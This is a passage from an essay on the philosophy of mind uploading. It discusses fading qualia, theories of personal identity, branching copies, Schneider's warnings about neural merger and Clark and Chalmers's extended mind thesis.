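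Both men accept, for the sake of argument, that the patient's behaviour would not change. They disagree about step 4. Searle's patient knows he is going blind but can't say so, so he isn't wrong about his experience. Chalmers replies that there is "no room" for this knowledge. The remaining neurons fire just as they would in a healthy brain, so nothing in the patient's head could be his amazement or his wish to cry out. This reply depends on the premise that a person's beliefs can't change unless the brain's functional organisation changes. Searle rejects that premise because he holds that functional role and causal relations are irrelevant to whether a conscious mental state exists.

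Chalmers has the better of this exchange, but partly because the two cases differ. Searle assumes only that the chips reproduce the inputs and outputs of the nervous system as a whole, so the surviving tissue could be doing something new while the chips control the patient's mouth. Chalmers assumes a perfect substitute for every neuron, and Searle would have to explain how anyone could form a new thought without any neuron behaving differently. Searle also offers his story only as a logical possibility, which Chalmers grants. In the real world, Searle thinks nobody could duplicate the causal powers of neurons in silicon, an idea he calls "empirically absurd".

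A more promising answer is to accept that Joe is wrong about his experience but deny that this is so strange. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Ned Block's objection that Joe's ability to observe his own experience has broken down. Calling Joe healthy because his organisation matches a healthy person's assumes what Chalmers set out to prove. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, are a real example of people who are wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that, unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning.

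Mogensen himself disputes step 2. If someone replaces a bronze statue bit by bit with gold, at some point there is no fact about whether it is still bronze. Likewise, if consciousness is a kind of brain activity, there may be no fact about whether a half-silicon patient is conscious. There would then be no stage at which the patient definitely has faded experiences and fails to notice. This reply works only if consciousness can have borderline cases, which both Chalmers and Searle deny. It also requires experience to be a single pattern across the whole brain. Otherwise, replacing every neuron involved in vision could take away sight while leaving the other senses conscious.

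Chalmers says that his argument falls short of proof, and no operation could prove it. A patient whose chips perfectly reproduced the neurons' signals would report that nothing had changed, whether or not their experience had. Moravec's button therefore can't test for experience. Schneider proposes a test in which doctors replace tissue with a chip and see whether the patient reports losing some part of consciousness. Such a report would reveal a faulty chip, but a perfect chip would pass even if the patient were no longer conscious.

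### Three views of survival

Suppose experience does continue. Whether it is still the same person's depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

The bodily view holds that a person lasts as long as their body, or at least their brain, while the psychological view holds that what must continue is an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character. An eighty-year-old woman may remember nothing from age six, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this chain is what people have reason to care about, even when it does not make the later person identical to the earlier one.

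| | Bodily continuity | Psychological continuity | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan destroys the original | The person dies | The person survives | About as good as surviving |
| The original stays alive | The original survives and the copy is someone new | Both have an equal claim to be the person | The copy keeps most of what matters |
| Gradual replacement | The person dies once too little brain is left | The person survives | What matters continues |

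The table gives the usual answers, but some supporters of the psychological view also require the chain of psychological connections to run through the same brain, in which case no copy would count as the same person.

Kurzweil argues against the bodily view in a passage that Nautilus reprints. He says that even long-lived neurons change all their molecules within a month, so a person can't be a particular collection of matter. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks. The best reply is that a living brain remains the same organ while it repairs itself, just as a ship remains the same ship through ordinary maintenance. Moravec's surgeon removes the brain instead of repairing it, so on the bodily view the patient dies. Searle's patient is a harder case for that view because his chips stay in his head and work alongside his neurons.

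### The case of two copies

Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, takes a strong form of the psychological view, which he calls "pattern identity". A person is the process going on in their head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". Imagine that a machine scans Ann, destroying her body, and sends the data to two receivers, which build Beth and Cleo. Both remember Ann's life equally well. If having Ann's pattern is enough to be Ann, then

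Ann = Beth

Ann = Cleo

and therefore

Beth = Cleo

But Beth and Cleo are in different rooms, and one could die while the other went on living. At least one of the first two lines must be false, and we can't tell which from either woman's psychology.

Moravec accepts that all three lines hold for an instant after the copying. He compares a person to a message, which is still one message when many books print it. In his view, destroying one copy immediately would kill nobody, because the copies have had no separate experiences yet. After a year they would be different people, and destroying either would be murder. This view is consistent if "Ann" names a pattern, as the title of a novel does. But Beth can feel fear and pain, and if she were threatened, Cleo's safety would not help her.

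Others add the condition that a person survives only if they have exactly one successor. That removes the contradiction, but makes survival depend on something that seems irrelevant. If only Beth exists, she is Ann, but if a technician in another city switches on the second receiver, Ann is dead, even though nothing about Beth has changed.

The continuity of a brain can also split between two people. Some people live with only one working half of their brain, and Parfit imagined a surgeon transplanting each half of his own into a different body. He argued that if either transplant alone would have saved him, it is hard to see how two successful transplants could be as bad as death. Since he can't be identical to two people, he concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival. In his view, his relation to each of them contains everything that ordinary survival does, except that ordinary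 survival leaves only one person.

Mark Johnston replies that a case as bizarre as division may be an exception. People could reasonably care about both successors if they ever divided, and still care about identity in ordinary life, where nobody divides. That seems a fair limit on Parfit's argument, but it gives little comfort to anyone who wants to be copied, because copying is the sort of case in which the exception would apply.

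### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider credits Kurzweil with considering these problems, but argues that a person can't be just a pattern. In an extract from her book *Artificial You* (2019), published by Nautilus, she uses as an example Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan he is horrified to find himself still in the scanner and still with the tumour, while the android has his memories and legal identity.

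Schneider concludes that to be Jake, someone must have the right pattern and must also have followed a continuous path through space and time. Only the man in the scanner has followed such a path. If she is right, Jake would not have become the android even if the scan had killed him.

In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider extends the warning to people who add one implant after another, asking, "At what point will you even be you?" Moravec's account of life after the operation gives her worry some support. He expects uploaded people to edit their personalities, starting with their capacity for boredom, and to swap memories until they mostly remember other people's experiences. On the psychological view, someone could survive the surgery and then gradually cease to exist through these changes.

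The best reply to Schneider is that Jake's case counts against scanning but not against slow replacement. If chips gradually replace brain tissue inside one skull, there is only one candidate to be the patient and no jump through space. Her argument against gradual merger has to rest on uncertainty, as it does in Turner and Schneider. They imagine a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Philosophers have disagreed about personal identity for centuries, so nobody can assure the customer that the process isn't fatal. They recommend that sellers disclose this dispute along with the medical risks, and that devices supplement healthy brain tissue and never replace it.

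A dying patient could reasonably take the risk anyway, since refusing would not save them. The advice looks sound for healthy people, who could lose everything and might get much of the same benefit from a device that leaves the brain intact.

### Whether people have already merged

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that minds already extend beyond the skull. One example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often rotate a shape on the screen to see whether it fits. If an implant did the same job, people would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason not to count using the button as thinking too.

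Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he checked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They conclude that Otto is a combination of a body and a notebook, so the self extends into the world as well.

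Gertler finds the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about processing. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a mind can depend on something without containing it. Clark and Chalmers can answer that they count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because of the role its entries play in his actions, not because he is in contact with it. Critics then have to explain why something that plays this role is part of the mind only if it is inside the skull.

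Everyday use of AI would usually fail Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Otto consults his notebook constantly, can get at it easily, trusts what he finds without checking, and has accepted each entry in the past. A chatbot may be as easy to reach, but a careful user checks its answers and won't have previously accepted the answer to a new question. Asking a chatbot is usually more like consulting an expert. An assistant that retrieves a person's own notes could meet all four conditions, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past acceptance is essential.

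Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. New Scientist reports that he also worries people will depend on online services that could become unavailable. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for writing and drawing with generative AI, and lists creative atrophy among the risks.

Otto's case is a good counterexample to the claim that joining a mind to a device must end the person. Turner and Schneider agree that, on the psychological view, a device like his notebook could even help him survive by preserving links to his past. But Otto uses his notebook alongside a living brain, and Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head. If his brain died, nobody would be left who wanted to visit the museum, even though the notebook still contained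 its address.
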